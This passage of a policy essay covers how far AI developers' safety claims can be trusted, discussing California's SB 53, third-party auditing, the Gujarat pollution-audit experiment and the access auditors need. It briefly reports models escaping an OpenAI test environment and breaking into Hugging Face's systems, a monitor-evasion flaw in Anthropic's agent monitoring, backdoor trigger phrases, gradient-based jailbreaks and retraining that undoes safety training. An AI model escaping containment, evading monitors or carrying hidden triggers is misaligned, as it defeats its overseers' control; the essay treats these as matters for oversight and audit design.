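Zhu does not accuse anyone of concealment, since the people who write these accounts may describe only the parts of a revision they care about. The percentages depend on judgement. Anthropic's Claude models did the first round of coding and all the reliability checks, and Zhu, who had written the coding rules, settled the disputes. Two further Claude models often disagreed with the final codes on whether a developer had announced a change fully or only in part. The strict figure depends on that distinction, so the lenient 30% is safer to quote. The DeepMind and OpenAI examples don't depend on the coding, because anyone can compare the texts.

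An incomplete list of changes is less serious than a false test result, and Zhu's figures don't measure how often developers get test results wrong. But the lists were unusually easy to check, because the old and new texts were generally public. Developers who were careless or selective in these lists may have been no more careful with claims that nobody could check.

### When a developer's word deserves belief

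People are right to give more weight to a statement that hurts whoever makes it. The theory of cheap talk gives some support for this. Everyone expects the sender to exaggerate upwards, so there is no obvious reason to doubt him when he says he is at the very bottom of the scale. When Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 is less honest under pressure than its recent models, or that some of its filters were off for eleven months, readers have little reason to suspect that it made this up.

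An admission is evidence only of what it admits, though, and a small one can make the rest of a document seem more candid than it is. Some admissions are also flattering. When a developer warns the public that its model is alarmingly good at breaking into computers, it also advertises the model to security firms.

Comparisons between a developer's own products can be informative too. In an example in Wolitzky's lecture, a seller has two goods, earns the same from either, and tells the buyer which is better. The seller has no reason to lie, so the buyer can believe him, and the chance of a sale rises from one half to two thirds. If the seller earned more from one of the goods, he would have a reason to recommend it even when it was worse. Developers usually want customers to move to the newest model, so a claim that it is better than the old one deserves less trust than an admission that it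 is worse in some respect.

Grossman's argument applies best to statements that outsiders can test. He contrasted the weight of a diamond, which any buyer can have measured, with a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world, which nobody can settle because "best" is too vague. In a system card, the closest equivalent to the diamond's weight is a test score published with the questions, the code and the exact version of the model, provided that outsiders can use that version. A developer that inflated such a score would run a real risk of being caught. Even readers who would never run the test benefit, because the developer knows that somebody might.

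Grossman also considered products whose quality buyers can't easily check, such as cars. Buyers can still tell when a car breaks down, so a seller can back his claims with a warranty, and a seller who refuses to offer one reveals that he expects breakdowns. An AI developer could likewise accept liability for a specified kind of failure, which would make its claims about ordinary faults more believable. Liability would add less credibility to claims about catastrophes, because the damage could exceed what the company could pay.

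### California's rules on disclosure and truthfulness

Grossman analyzed only sellers who tell the truth. *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure* explains that, in practice, keeping sellers honest requires sufficiently strong antifraud law. California now has a law of this kind for AI, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53 (*Senate Bill No. 53*, 2025). Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026.

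SB 53 requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish a safety framework, follow it and review it every year. If they change it materially, they have 30 days to publish the new version with a justification. They must also publish a transparency report when they release a model. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's summary, *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), this report must give the results of the developer's catastrophic risk assessments and describe any role outside evaluators played. A developer that already includes this in its system card has complied.

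The law also forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and forbids large developers from misstating whether they are following their own framework. California needs both these bans and its disclosure requirements, because a developer could comply with the bans alone by saying nothing, and with the disclosure requirements alone by publishing a false report.

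Developers still have some reason to stay silent. A commenter on *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, a summary on the online forum LessWrong, objected that companies now have a reason to avoid discussing catastrophic risk in interviews and on their websites. The objection has little force for topics in the required reports, where developers must write something, but more for information they would otherwise have volunteered.

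The ban on false statements is also fairly narrow. The California Legislature defined a catastrophic risk as a risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage. A false figure for a model's accuracy at reading medical scans would probably fall outside the ban, though other laws might cover it. The law firm ZwillGen notes that developers may redact their reports to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security.

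Lawmakers also weakened the bill through amendments, which are listed in an analysis for the California Legislature. One exempts false statements that a developer made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances. This is fair to developers who make honest mistakes, but it also lets a developer whose poor tests missed a danger report low risk without breaking the rule, unless a court finds its belief unreasonable. Under another amendment, the public reports no longer include assessments of models that a developer uses only internally. Developers send summaries of these assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services, which keeps them confidential.

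A third reduced the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. According to PolicyRisk's *California SB 53*, the maximum applies to each violation, and only the state's Attorney General can sue to recover it. The full set of duties applies to companies with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies take in more than $1 million a day, so the largest fine for one false statement is less than a day's revenue. If such a company thought it had a 10% chance of being caught, the expected fine would be $100,000, and delaying a release could easily lose it more than that. Embarrassment in front of customers and regulators is probably the bigger deterrent.

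The rule on revisions also has a gap, because a developer must justify a change to its framework but need not list each commitment it changed. Zhu argues that readers cannot check a revision without such a list. By Zhu's strict measure, developers' accounts missed 60% of material changes in three revisions made before the law took effect and 67% in five made after. These eight revisions give no sign that the law helped, but they are too few to show that it made no difference.

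The Attorney General can act on a false claim only after learning of it. Staff are the people most likely to know whether a claim about process, such as which version a company tested, is false. SB 53 therefore protects employees who report their employer. According to *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, they may go to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager or certain colleagues. They need reasonable cause to believe either that the developer has broken the law or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public through a catastrophic risk.

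Cheap-talk theory suggests why a second informed source is so useful. In another case from Wolitzky's lecture, two senders know the truth, and both tell it because the receiver can respond to any disagreement in a way that hurts them both. Whistleblower law instead aims to protect one of the two, the whistleblower, from harm, but it has a similar effect on the developer, which must consider that an insider could contradict a false statement. This makes the developer's document somewhat more credible even if nobody comes forward.

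The protection has gaps. Lawmakers dropped contractors from it, although contractors may see things that employees don't. It also doesn't cover employees who go to journalists, though California's other whistleblower protections still apply. And an employee has to know that a statement is false, which is less likely when one team runs the tests and another writes the report.

In *Trust but Verify*, a November 2026 report for the Carnegie Endowment, Scott Singer, Marta Ziosi and colleagues describe SB 53 as an arrangement in which companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while government bodies verify the companies' claims. They call it a critical first step and report that it has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. They also write that California needs to strengthen its capacity to evaluate models. Until it does, the state will be trusting companies'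 claims more than verifying them.

### What documentation is good for

Much of what developers write is uncontroversial, and readers can generally believe it. A developer gains nothing by misleading customers about which languages its model handles or how much text it accepts, because they would soon find out and complain. When developers and customers want the same thing, even unverified statements can convey the whole truth. The cards that took Hugging Face's employee 40 minutes each suggest that this useful documentation can also be quick to produce.

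Publishing a claim also puts it on record, so people can hold the developer to it later. Zhu could catch DeepMind dropping a number only because DeepMind had once published it. The Attorney General likewise needs a definite statement before calling it false.

This works only if the old versions remain available. Zhu found nine cases in which a developer had replaced a file with a changed text under the same address or version label. Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework lists changes across four versions, but the company has withdrawn the first three, so readers cannot check the list against them. An auditor with only the current text would mistake a promise that had been weakened without announcement for the original, so anyone who plans to rely on one of these documents should keep a dated copy.

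Auditors can also use a document to decide where to look. Nine of the 13 companies in the 2025 index published a list of the risks they had considered, which lets outsiders test for the same risks and ask about any that are missing. Auditors can request the specific records behind a redaction, a score published without a method, or a test that appeared in the last system card but not in the current one. They have little time inside a company, and without the document they would spend much of it finding out what the company claims.

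## Who audits a developer, and who pays

A third-party audit is an assessment of a developer's claims or practices by an independent organisation, usually with access to non-public information. It adds to the developer's own word only if the auditor is free to contradict the developer. An auditor that depends on the developer for fees or for access to its next model is less free to do so, even if it is nominally independent. Accountants, credit-rating agencies and pollution inspectors faced this problem long before AI auditors did, so there is some evidence about which rules help.

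### The 2020 proposal

The 2020 report described four possible kinds of auditor: an independent body with government backing and the power to punish, a government agency, a private expert organisation, or the company itself, which would publish some of the results. Companies already do roughly the last of these when they publish system cards. Today most outside assessment of the leading models comes from government institutes such as UK AISI and a few specialist non-profits such as METR.

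The report did not settle who should pay for audits. It named the audited companies, the industry's largest firms and taxpayers as candidates, and recommended a task force to study how to conduct and fund audits. It also discussed "regulatory markets", in which a government sets the result it wants, such as a certain level of safety, and private organisations compete to design and run the technical oversight that achieves it. The government would not have to employ all the specialists itself. But if developers could choose their overseer, they would have a reason to pick a lenient one, and overseers competing for their business would have a reason to be lenient.

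A year later, several of the same researchers added in *Filling gaps in trustworthy development of AI* (Avin, Belfield and colleagues, 2021) that auditing builds trust only if people trust the auditors and failing an audit has meaningful consequences.

### Outsiders the company did not choose

*Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) looks for lessons in older kinds of audit. It notes that some of the most striking discoveries of bias in AI came from journalists, academics and campaigners whom no company had hired. The American standards agency NIST, for example, had tested face-recognition software regularly for years without comparing error rates between demographic groups. Some systems turned out to be up to 100 times more likely to misidentify Asian and African American people than white men, but this emerged only after outside researchers published an audit called Gender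 Shades. Yet most of the laws and bills the paper examines were written for audits that the company itself commissions, pays for and controls.

Raji and her colleagues compared 13 audit schemes, covering products and institutions from children's toys to nursing homes. Ten were third-party schemes. In six of those, the audited company chose and paid a private auditor. In the other four, a regulator chose the auditor and a public body carried out the audit. Letting companies choose and pay their own auditors, which worries people in AI, is therefore common in other fields. Raji and her colleagues warned that if the company also decides what the auditor may examine, and little happens after the audit, it may work no better than an audit the company does itself.

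Their examples from AI were two companies that sell hiring software. HireVue commissioned an audit from a consultancy called ORCAA, which reviewed the documentation for only one of HireVue's assessments and did not independently test the company's data or models. HireVue publicized the audit itself, and readers had to sign a non-disclosure agreement to see the results. The other company, Pymetrics, helped frame its auditors' questions. Neither arrangement shows that the auditors got anything wrong, but readers could not have learned much from the fact that the audits took place.

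Raji and her colleagues recommended that a regulator or accreditation body choose the auditor, or that a central fund pay the auditor. They also recommended an oversight board to discipline bad auditors and a register of audit results to stop companies from hiding them. They wanted law firms, journalists and public-interest groups to be eligible as auditors, because academics tend to choose new questions over those that matter most to the people affected.

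### Where the pressure comes from

A company can influence an auditor by choosing it, paying it, controlling what it publishes, or deciding whether to give it access again. A rule that addresses one of these may not address the others.

There is fairly strong evidence that letting those being audited choose their auditors favors lenient ones. Raji and her co-authors cite studies that found car owners tend to avoid emissions-testing stations that fail cars, so lenient stations win business. In an analysis of nearly 17,000 audits of suppliers, inspectors were also more lenient with businesses they had inspected before. The evidence for forcing companies to change auditors regularly is mixed, because a departing auditor takes her knowledge of the company with her.

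An auditor can depend on a client's money even when the audit fee is fixed. The energy company Enron also bought consulting from its auditor, Arthur Andersen, and many people blame Andersen's fear of losing such a lucrative client for the accounts that overstated Enron's profits by $1.5 billion. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) reports that AI evaluators get money from both philanthropy and AI companies. Philanthropic money removes the financial tie to the developer, but *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that some evaluators have been attacked for their close ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that has long worried about catastrophic risks from AI. Those critics presumably expect evaluators to exaggerate the danger, whereas people who worry about company money expect them to play it down.

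A developer that can veto the publication of audits can commission several and publish only the favorable results. Suppose a flawed model has a 50% chance of passing any one audit. If the developer commissions three independent audits and can suppress the failures, it has an 87.5% chance of getting at least one pass to publish. Readers who see only that pass won't know about the other two audits.

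In practice, the terms of publication vary widely. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) records evaluators publishing after a company has reviewed and possibly redacted their work, and a company writing its own summary of an evaluator's findings. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) warns about exit clauses that let a developer keep adverse findings private and disclose only that a review happened. It also describes a better arrangement, in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR non-public information for its *Frontier Risk Report* and let it publish without their approval. However, METR removed some supporting context without marking each omission.

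The need for future access may be the hardest of these pressures to remove. Developers take part in evaluations voluntarily, and Brundage and colleagues note that an evaluator who wants to see the next model may feel pressure to soften criticism of the current one. Even a non-profit that takes no money from the developer can face this pressure. A financial auditor who loses one client can look for another among thousands of companies, but only a few companies build the most advanced AI models.

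### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

The best evidence that rules about hiring and paying auditors change what they report comes from factories in western India. In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat introduced audits for plants likely to pollute heavily. An auditor had to visit each plant three times a year, measure its pollution and report to the state regulator.

The scheme's rules already included safeguards like those people now propose for AI. Audit teams had to renew their certificates every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years running, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports. But each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost around 40,000, which suggests that many auditors were not taking all the readings they reported.

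Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system over two years. They took 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat and put about half of them, at random, under new rules:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
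- Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, typically about ten days after the auditor's visit.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

The other plants kept the existing audit system. Near the end of the second year, the colleges also took readings at a sample of those plants, so Duflo and her colleagues could compare auditors' reports with actual pollution under both systems.

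Under the old rules the reports were badly distorted. Auditors put only 7% of readings for particulates, one of the main air pollutants, above the legal limit, while the colleges put 59% above it. Auditors reported 73% of readings between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself, while the colleges found 19% in that range. Someone inventing numbers would have reason to choose one just under the limit, because it would pass without looking unusual.

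Across all the pollutants, the results for the two groups were approximately as follows. The last row is calculated from the first two.

| | Plant chose and paid the auditor | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Readings truly within the limit | 56% | 62% |
| Readings that auditors reported as within it | 85% | 67% |
| Share of reported passes that were false, at least | 34% | 8% |

At least a third of the passes issued under the old system were false. False passes fell by about 80% under the new rules. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once, and Duflo and her colleagues found that these same firms reported more truthfully at the plants under the new rules. The improvement was therefore not due to the new system attracting more honest auditors.

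The plants also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, with most of the reduction at the dirtiest plants, which had the most to lose from an accurate report.

The experiment doesn't show that changing who pays would be enough. Duflo and her colleagues tested the four changes as a package, and they argue that the parts depend on one another. Without random assignment, for example, an auditor known for leniency would still have won work, and without the repeat visits, a plant could have paid its auditor on the side. The new fee was also almost double the old one. The researchers have non-experimental evidence that the accuracy bonus helped in the second year, but no similar estimate for paying auditors from a central pool.

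AI audits also lack a close equivalent to a pollution reading. Two laboratories can measure particulates in the same chimney and expect to agree, but two competent auditors could examine the same model and disagree about whether its risks are low. Brundage and colleagues suggest having a second auditor repeat an audit with the same access, which is probably the closest match to Gujarat's repeat visits. A repeat audit would work best for claims narrow enough to have a right answer, such as a test score or the version of the model tested.

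### Rules proposed for AI auditors

Evaluators have begun to write their own rules. In December 2025, eight organisations, including METR, Transluce and RAND, founded the AI Evaluator Forum. Its first standard, AEF-1, is meant as a baseline for contracts between evaluators and developers. As Brundage and colleagues describe it, payment must not depend on the results, and evaluators must disclose conflicts of interest, including financial dependence. Evaluators should choose their own methods and criteria instead of just confirming the company's. They should also state who did the work, what it covered, and what limits the developer placed on access and publication.

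These terms are sensible, but they still let the developer choose its evaluator. Even if the fee doesn't depend on the result, the developer can take the result into account when deciding whether to rehire the evaluator the next year. Gujarat's auditors were in that position under the old system.

*Frontier AI Auditing* goes further, proposing that a lead auditor hold no direct shares in the company she audits and that everyone else on the team disclose theirs. Banning all shareholders would exclude many of the few people qualified to do the work, since AI experts often own shares in AI companies. Brundage is now at AVERI, another founding member of the Forum, and several of his co-authors work for organisations that evaluate models. They know the problems first-hand, but their organisations would also gain work if audits became routine.

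They also want cooling-off periods for people who move between auditors and developers. If a long wait would leave too few experts, someone who recently left a developer could do a narrow technical task under a lead auditor who has no such ties. Audit firms would keep audits separate from consulting to avoid the conflict of interest Andersen had at Enron, where it did both.

Limits on revenue from any one client are harder to apply to AI auditing. Other fields typically treat a client as too important to lose once it provides 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees. An audit firm whose only clients were six AI developers paying equal fees would get almost 17% of its revenue from each, which exceeds both limits. It would need seven such clients to meet the 15% limit and ten to meet the 10% limit. Brundage and colleagues accept that AI may need a higher threshold, or that audit firms may have to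 take on other kinds of work.

The more radical option is to stop the audited company from paying its auditor at all. The same authors estimate, with great uncertainty, that audits could cost from about $300,000 for a basic one to several million dollars a year for the most demanding. These sums are small by the industry's standards. Other sources of money they list include insurers, a regulator-run pool, an industry levy, and businesses that use AI for high-stakes work. An insurer has a strong reason to estimate risk accurately, because it loses money if it underestimates. But that holds only for losses it would have to cover, so a policy with a cap gives it little reason to study disasters far above the cap.

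Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that frontier companies pay into an AI Assessment Fund, which their industry association, the Frontier Model Forum, would help to start. This would make auditors less dependent on any one developer, but the industry would still be their customer unless someone else chose the auditors and controlled the money. In Gujarat, neither the plants nor the auditors controlled the pooled money.

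Brundage and colleagues do not recommend a particular payment model, because there is little evidence apart from the Gujarat trial. They do recommend an "auditor of auditors" like the board the United States created after Enron to oversee financial auditors. It would set standards, inspect audits and withdraw credentials. Many of its board members would come from outside the AI and auditing industries, so that neither industry could easily take it over.

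### What laws and pledges require

As of December 2026, the law on AI audits is new and uneven. *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, an October summary by the advocacy group Transparency Coalition, covers measures that Illinois, California and Virginia passed this year. *Frontier AI Auditing* gives the main terms of the European Union's code of practice. Stan (2026) reports the deadlines under the White House accord that six companies signed in September, in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

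| Measure | What it does about outside auditors | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Requires frontier developers to have an independent third-party audit every year; sets rules on access and on keeping and publishing results | Law |
| California SB 813 | Asks a state agency to convene groups that will set standards for independent verifiers | Law |
| California AB 1405 | Creates a register of AI auditors and bans unregistered ones from offering or conducting audits | Law |
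| Virginia HB 797 | Directs a state commission to study the licensing of auditors and recommend legislation | Law, but only a study so far |
| EU code of practice | Requires signatories to undergo independent external evaluation, if they can find qualified assessors | Voluntary to sign; signing helps a company show that it complies with the EU's AI Act |
| White House accord | Six companies are to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 | Voluntary |

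Illinois has the firmest rule because a developer there cannot go without an audit. An annual requirement also weakens a developer's threat to deny an auditor future access, since the developer will have to let some auditor in the next year. But the threat remains if the developer can pick a different auditor each time.

California's register could help customers tell an audit firm from a public-relations firm, but its effect depends heavily on how the state defines an audit. A broad definition could exclude the unregistered academics and journalists whom Raji and her colleagues wanted to bring in, while a narrow one could let companies buy a similar service under another name.

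The European code's exception for companies that cannot find a suitable assessor matters because assessors are scarce. Brundage and colleagues estimated in January 2026 that only a few hundred people worked full-time on such assessments of frontier AI, so a company that claims the exception may well be telling the truth. Meta and the Chinese developers had not signed the code at that point.

The six companies in the White House accord are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. According to Stan, they are also to form internal safety teams and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December. They have until 31 January 2027 to put minimum internal standards for those controls in place, so an auditor could start work a month before there are standards to audit against. There is no deadline for finishing the audit, and a company could keep its promise by signing a contract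 with an auditor on 31 December. The companies will also hire the auditors themselves, whereas *Frontier AI Auditing* had called for progress by the end of 2026 towards payment that doesn't run through the audited company.

In 2025, the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* said that member developers would use outside assessments "where appropriate", which left them to decide when that was. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reported that by September 2026 Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing an industry body to test advanced models before release. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, had suggested modelling one on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which oversees American stockbrokers. Such a body could stop developers from choosing lenient testers if they all had to use it and did not control its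 verdicts.

### What companies do with the findings

Avin and his colleagues' other condition was that failing an audit should have consequences. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* is the broadest attempt so far to find out whether it does. Stephen Casper and three co-authors, who published it in November 2026, reviewed 449 evaluation reports by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations, dating from March 2023 to August 2026. They identified 1,120 distinct findings about frontier models and classed 211 as adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer that might point to a credible safety hazard, judged by developers' own safety frameworks.

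Of those, 179 met the researchers' criteria for significant risk. For 154 of them (86%), the researchers found no publicly documented company response that was specific and proportionate. A response counted only if the company announced a definite step, such as a new safeguard or a change to the model, and explicitly linked it to the finding. The researchers also found effects on policy for 40 of the 211 adverse findings, but only one case involved binding action.

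The 86% may include warnings that companies acted on, because a developer that fixes a flaw without announcing it, or announces the fix without crediting the outsider who found the flaw, would count as not responding. Companies sometimes have good reasons for this, since details of a repair can help an attacker. But an outsider cannot tell an unannounced repair from no repair, so the person who reported the problem has only the company's word that it is gone.

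*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) proposes a way to close this gap without publishing everything. After an adverse finding, the company would send the verifier and a body that oversees verifiers a written account of what it had done and why. The verifier would then retest the system and check that the repair had not broken anything else. Raji and colleagues describe a rule in American financial regulation under which the board that inspects audit firms keeps certain defects private if the firm fixes them within twelve months. A similar rule could give AI developers a reason to make repairs promptly and let someone confirm them.

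Gujarat's plants had a stronger reason to act on bad audit reports than AI developers do. In the year before the experiment, the regulator had cited about a quarter of the plants for violations and cut off water or electricity to about a tenth. When audits became more accurate, a dirty plant could expect a penalty. An equally accurate AI audit may have less effect, because the developer can decide what to do about most findings.

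### Audits that lend legitimacy

Some critics think weak audits would be worse than none. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a badly designed system could protect AI companies more than people. In *Who Audits the Auditors?*, Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini point out that without agreed standards, a company's claim to have been audited is itself hard to verify and may make harm worse. For example, the face-recognition company Clearview AI advertised perfect accuracy, measured by a method it attributed to the American Civil Liberties Union, but the main complaint against the company was about where it had obtained images of people's faces, which an accuracy test does not address.

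Auditors who work closely with a developer may also become reluctant to criticise it. In September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, with the right to publish what they found. The company could redact sensitive material, but not findings that were merely unfavourable. In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Krywko quotes the law professor Lilian Edwards calling the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, described evaluators who get a desk and a badge, enjoy Friday drinks with the staff, and then find it hard to criticise their friends. But he also insists that auditors need access to people more than to documents, which requires some contact with staff. Financial auditors face the same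 tension, and nobody has found a rule that removes it.

Defenders of auditing reply that without it, companies would be left to assess themselves. Brundage and colleagues argue that publishing more documents can't replace audits, because some of the evidence has to stay confidential and takes an expert to interpret. They also want each audit report to state its scope, its exclusions and how much confidence its conclusions deserve. A reader could then give little weight to an audit like HireVue's without dismissing all audits.

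The critics are right about audits for which the company chooses the auditor, sets the questions and can suppress the findings. But the Gujarat experiment is a good reason not to give up on auditing. Before it, the regulator considered its auditors' reports useless for enforcement and reviewed them mostly as a formality, and the plants had gone to court to abolish the scheme. Within two years, many of the same auditors were writing mostly true reports. That change required a regulator with the power to make every plant accept an auditor it had not chosen. No American state has yet clearly claimed that power over AI developers.

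## How much access an audit needs

Even an independent auditor can report only on what the developer lets her see. The European Union's code of practice calls for "appropriate" access to models, which it does not define, and at least 20 business days for most evaluations. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) report in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that outside evaluators had only a week with each of two recent Anthropic models, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. More time helps with any audit, but an auditor with the wrong kind of access cannot check some claims however long she has.

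### What each kind of access lets an auditor check

With black-box access, an auditor can check claims about a model's behavior, such as "it refuses to help with nerve agents". A single counterexample refutes that claim. To learn whether the model is unable to help or just declines to, she needs a version without safety filters or training to refuse. Developers can provide that version while still showing her only its outputs. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that an informative audit needs at least black-box access. Such access gives direct evidence about the system under audit, works for any model design, and is less risky than deeper access.

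The next step up is to see **output probabilities**. A language model writes by giving every possible next word a probability and then picking one, and a black-box tester sees only the pick. Suppose a developer claims that its model would give a certain four-word dangerous instruction less than once in a million tries. The tester would need about three million replies without the instruction to be 95% confident of that. If she can see the probabilities, she only has to multiply those of the four words, each given the words before it:

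0.1 × 0.05 × 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.00001

That is one in 100,000, so the claim is wrong by a factor of ten. The true rate of harmful answers may be higher still, because the model could phrase the same instruction differently.

Auditors need **weights and activations** to check claims about how a model reaches its answers. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that might flatter users by agreeing with their politics. Queries can't rule this out, but an auditor who can read the activations can train a simple program to predict from them whether the user has claimed to be liberal or conservative. If the program does no better than chance, the model probably hasn't kept the information and so can't act on it, though the program may just be too weak to find it. If the predictions are good, the auditor still has to find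 out whether the model uses the information.

**Permission to retrain** a model helps an auditor check a claim that the developer has removed a dangerous ability. From outside, a model that has lost the ability looks much like one that still has it but doesn't show it. Casper and his co-authors cite several studies in which further training on a small number of harmful examples almost entirely undid a model's safety training. If a few examples bring the ability back, the model had never lost it. The auditor has to use only a few, because more might teach the model the ability anew. A developer can allow retraining through a remote service without revealing the model's weights, as OpenAI did with GPT-3.5.

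Claims about process depend on **material around the model**, such as training data, code, logs, decision records and interviews with staff. Nobody can confirm "we removed papers on engineering viruses from the training data" without examining the data. Researchers who searched widely used public datasets found hateful and child-abuse material that others had overlooked. Full internal test results can show whether the company published only the scores it got with safeguards on. Developers sometimes offer much less. OpenAI once gave METR a statement that the company's internal results did not contradict METR's findings, and METR had to take that statement on trust.

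In 2026 a few developers began to let evaluators work inside the company with roughly an employee's access. In March, according to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, one METR staff member spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. Changing a single setting caused the system to mislabel the agents' activity, which made that activity much less likely to be monitored. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. Outsiders can therefore hardly test a developer's claim that it monitors its internal agents. *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026), by the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, gives another example of a claim that is hard to test from outside, that no model ever tried to subvert its developer's controls while the company was using it internally.

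Auditors can work inside a company and still have limited access. In the summer of 2026, METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating how the company's models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face's systems. They could not query the model involved or directly examine the relevant infrastructure data, and they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

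### The case against relying on black-box audits

Casper and his colleagues start their argument with the number of possible inputs. Suppose someone has trained a model to misbehave when its input contains a secret three-word phrase. A vocabulary of 50,000 words allows 125 trillion such phrases, and a tester who tried a million a second would need about four years to try them all. In practice, testers try the inputs they think of, and a developer that knows those inputs can correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw. A tester can ask the model why it gave an answer, but the explanation may not match how the model reached that answer.

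An auditor with white-box access can search for failures more efficiently. She can compute the gradient, which is how much each small change to the input would shift the output, and use it to find inputs that cause a failure. Casper and colleagues report that several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 came from this method. The attackers did not have either model's weights, so they developed the attacks on an open model and then tried them on the closed ones. White-box methods can therefore expose failures in a product even when its users see only outputs.

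The same example partly supports black-box audits, since the attackers succeeded without seeing inside their targets. Casper and colleagues also concede that some black-box methods are competitive for language models, and that some of the best attacks come from people writing prompts by hand. In 2021, while lobbying over the EU's AI Act, Google claimed there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than access to its source code, such as testing inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call this unsubstantiated. Google was probably right that source code alone reveals little about a language model, whose behaviour comes mostly from its weights, but this doesn't justify withholding the weights from auditors.

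Black-box access is often enough to check claims that a model can or does do something, but the argument against it holds for claims that something is absent. Casper and his co-authors also want auditors to state what access they had, and the AEF-1 standard calls for this too. *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an AI Evaluator Forum document signed by more than 100 people, asks for the same openness from evaluators who work inside companies.

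### Leaks, lawsuits and cost

Developers object to deeper access mainly because it makes theft easier, and Charnock and colleagues accept that it does. Even output probabilities can reveal some of a model's internal dimensions, and an evaluator who works with several companies might carry know-how from one to another.

Casper and his colleagues reply that an auditor can work through a remote service that runs her analyses on the model but never sends her the weights. They admit that this doesn't fully protect the weights. For example, an auditor of the loan model from the start of the report might be allowed to read the activation *b* but not the weights. She enters an applicant with a debt of 5 who lives outside the district, and *b* is 1. When she moves the applicant into the district, *b* rises to 3, so she knows that the hidden weight on the district is 2. Recovering a large model's weights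 this way would take vastly more work, but the developer would still need a way to contest requests that reveal too much, and a neutral party to settle the dispute.

Alternatively, the auditor can go to the model. The developer gives her a locked room and a company laptop, and checks what she takes away. Other industries do this routinely:

- The International Atomic Energy Agency sends inspectors into nuclear plants.
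- In patent lawsuits, one side's experts read the other side's source code on a secured computer and may not remove copies.
- Companies planning a merger share sensitive data in "clean rooms", physical or digital, which log every access and from which nobody can remove material.

Confidentiality contracts and waiting periods before an auditor may join a competitor add some protection against leaks. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (2025) cautions that these safeguards should not weaken protections for whistleblowers. Casper and colleagues point out that a developer's own staff may be a bigger source of leaks than auditors, because AI companies regularly hire one another's researchers.

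Evaluators' secrets can also leak, since private test questions sent to a developer's servers may end up in the next model's training data. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, ran Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on private safety questions inside a secure enclave, an isolated part of a chip, so that Google could not read the questions and the evaluators could not copy the model's weights. An earlier trial with Anthropic and UK AISI had used only GPT-2, a small and old model, and five rows of test data. The method protects both sides unless the cloud provider and the chip's manufacturer collude. In this pilot, Google was both the developer and the cloud provider, so the evaluators' protection depended heavily on the manufacturer.

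Audits can also create legal risk for the companies being audited. After a data breach at the bank Capital One, a federal court ordered the bank to hand over a report by its own security consultant. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* warns that as long as assessments are voluntary, companies that cooperate may face more legal risk than those that refuse. Requiring assessments by law for every company would remove that unfairness, but the companies would still face the risk.

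Audits also take up the time of engineers, lawyers and managers, but so do incidents. OpenAI said that the Hugging Face break-in temporarily slowed its model development and "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research". An audit that prevented one such incident could easily save more time and money than it took, but nobody can promise that an audit would prevent one.

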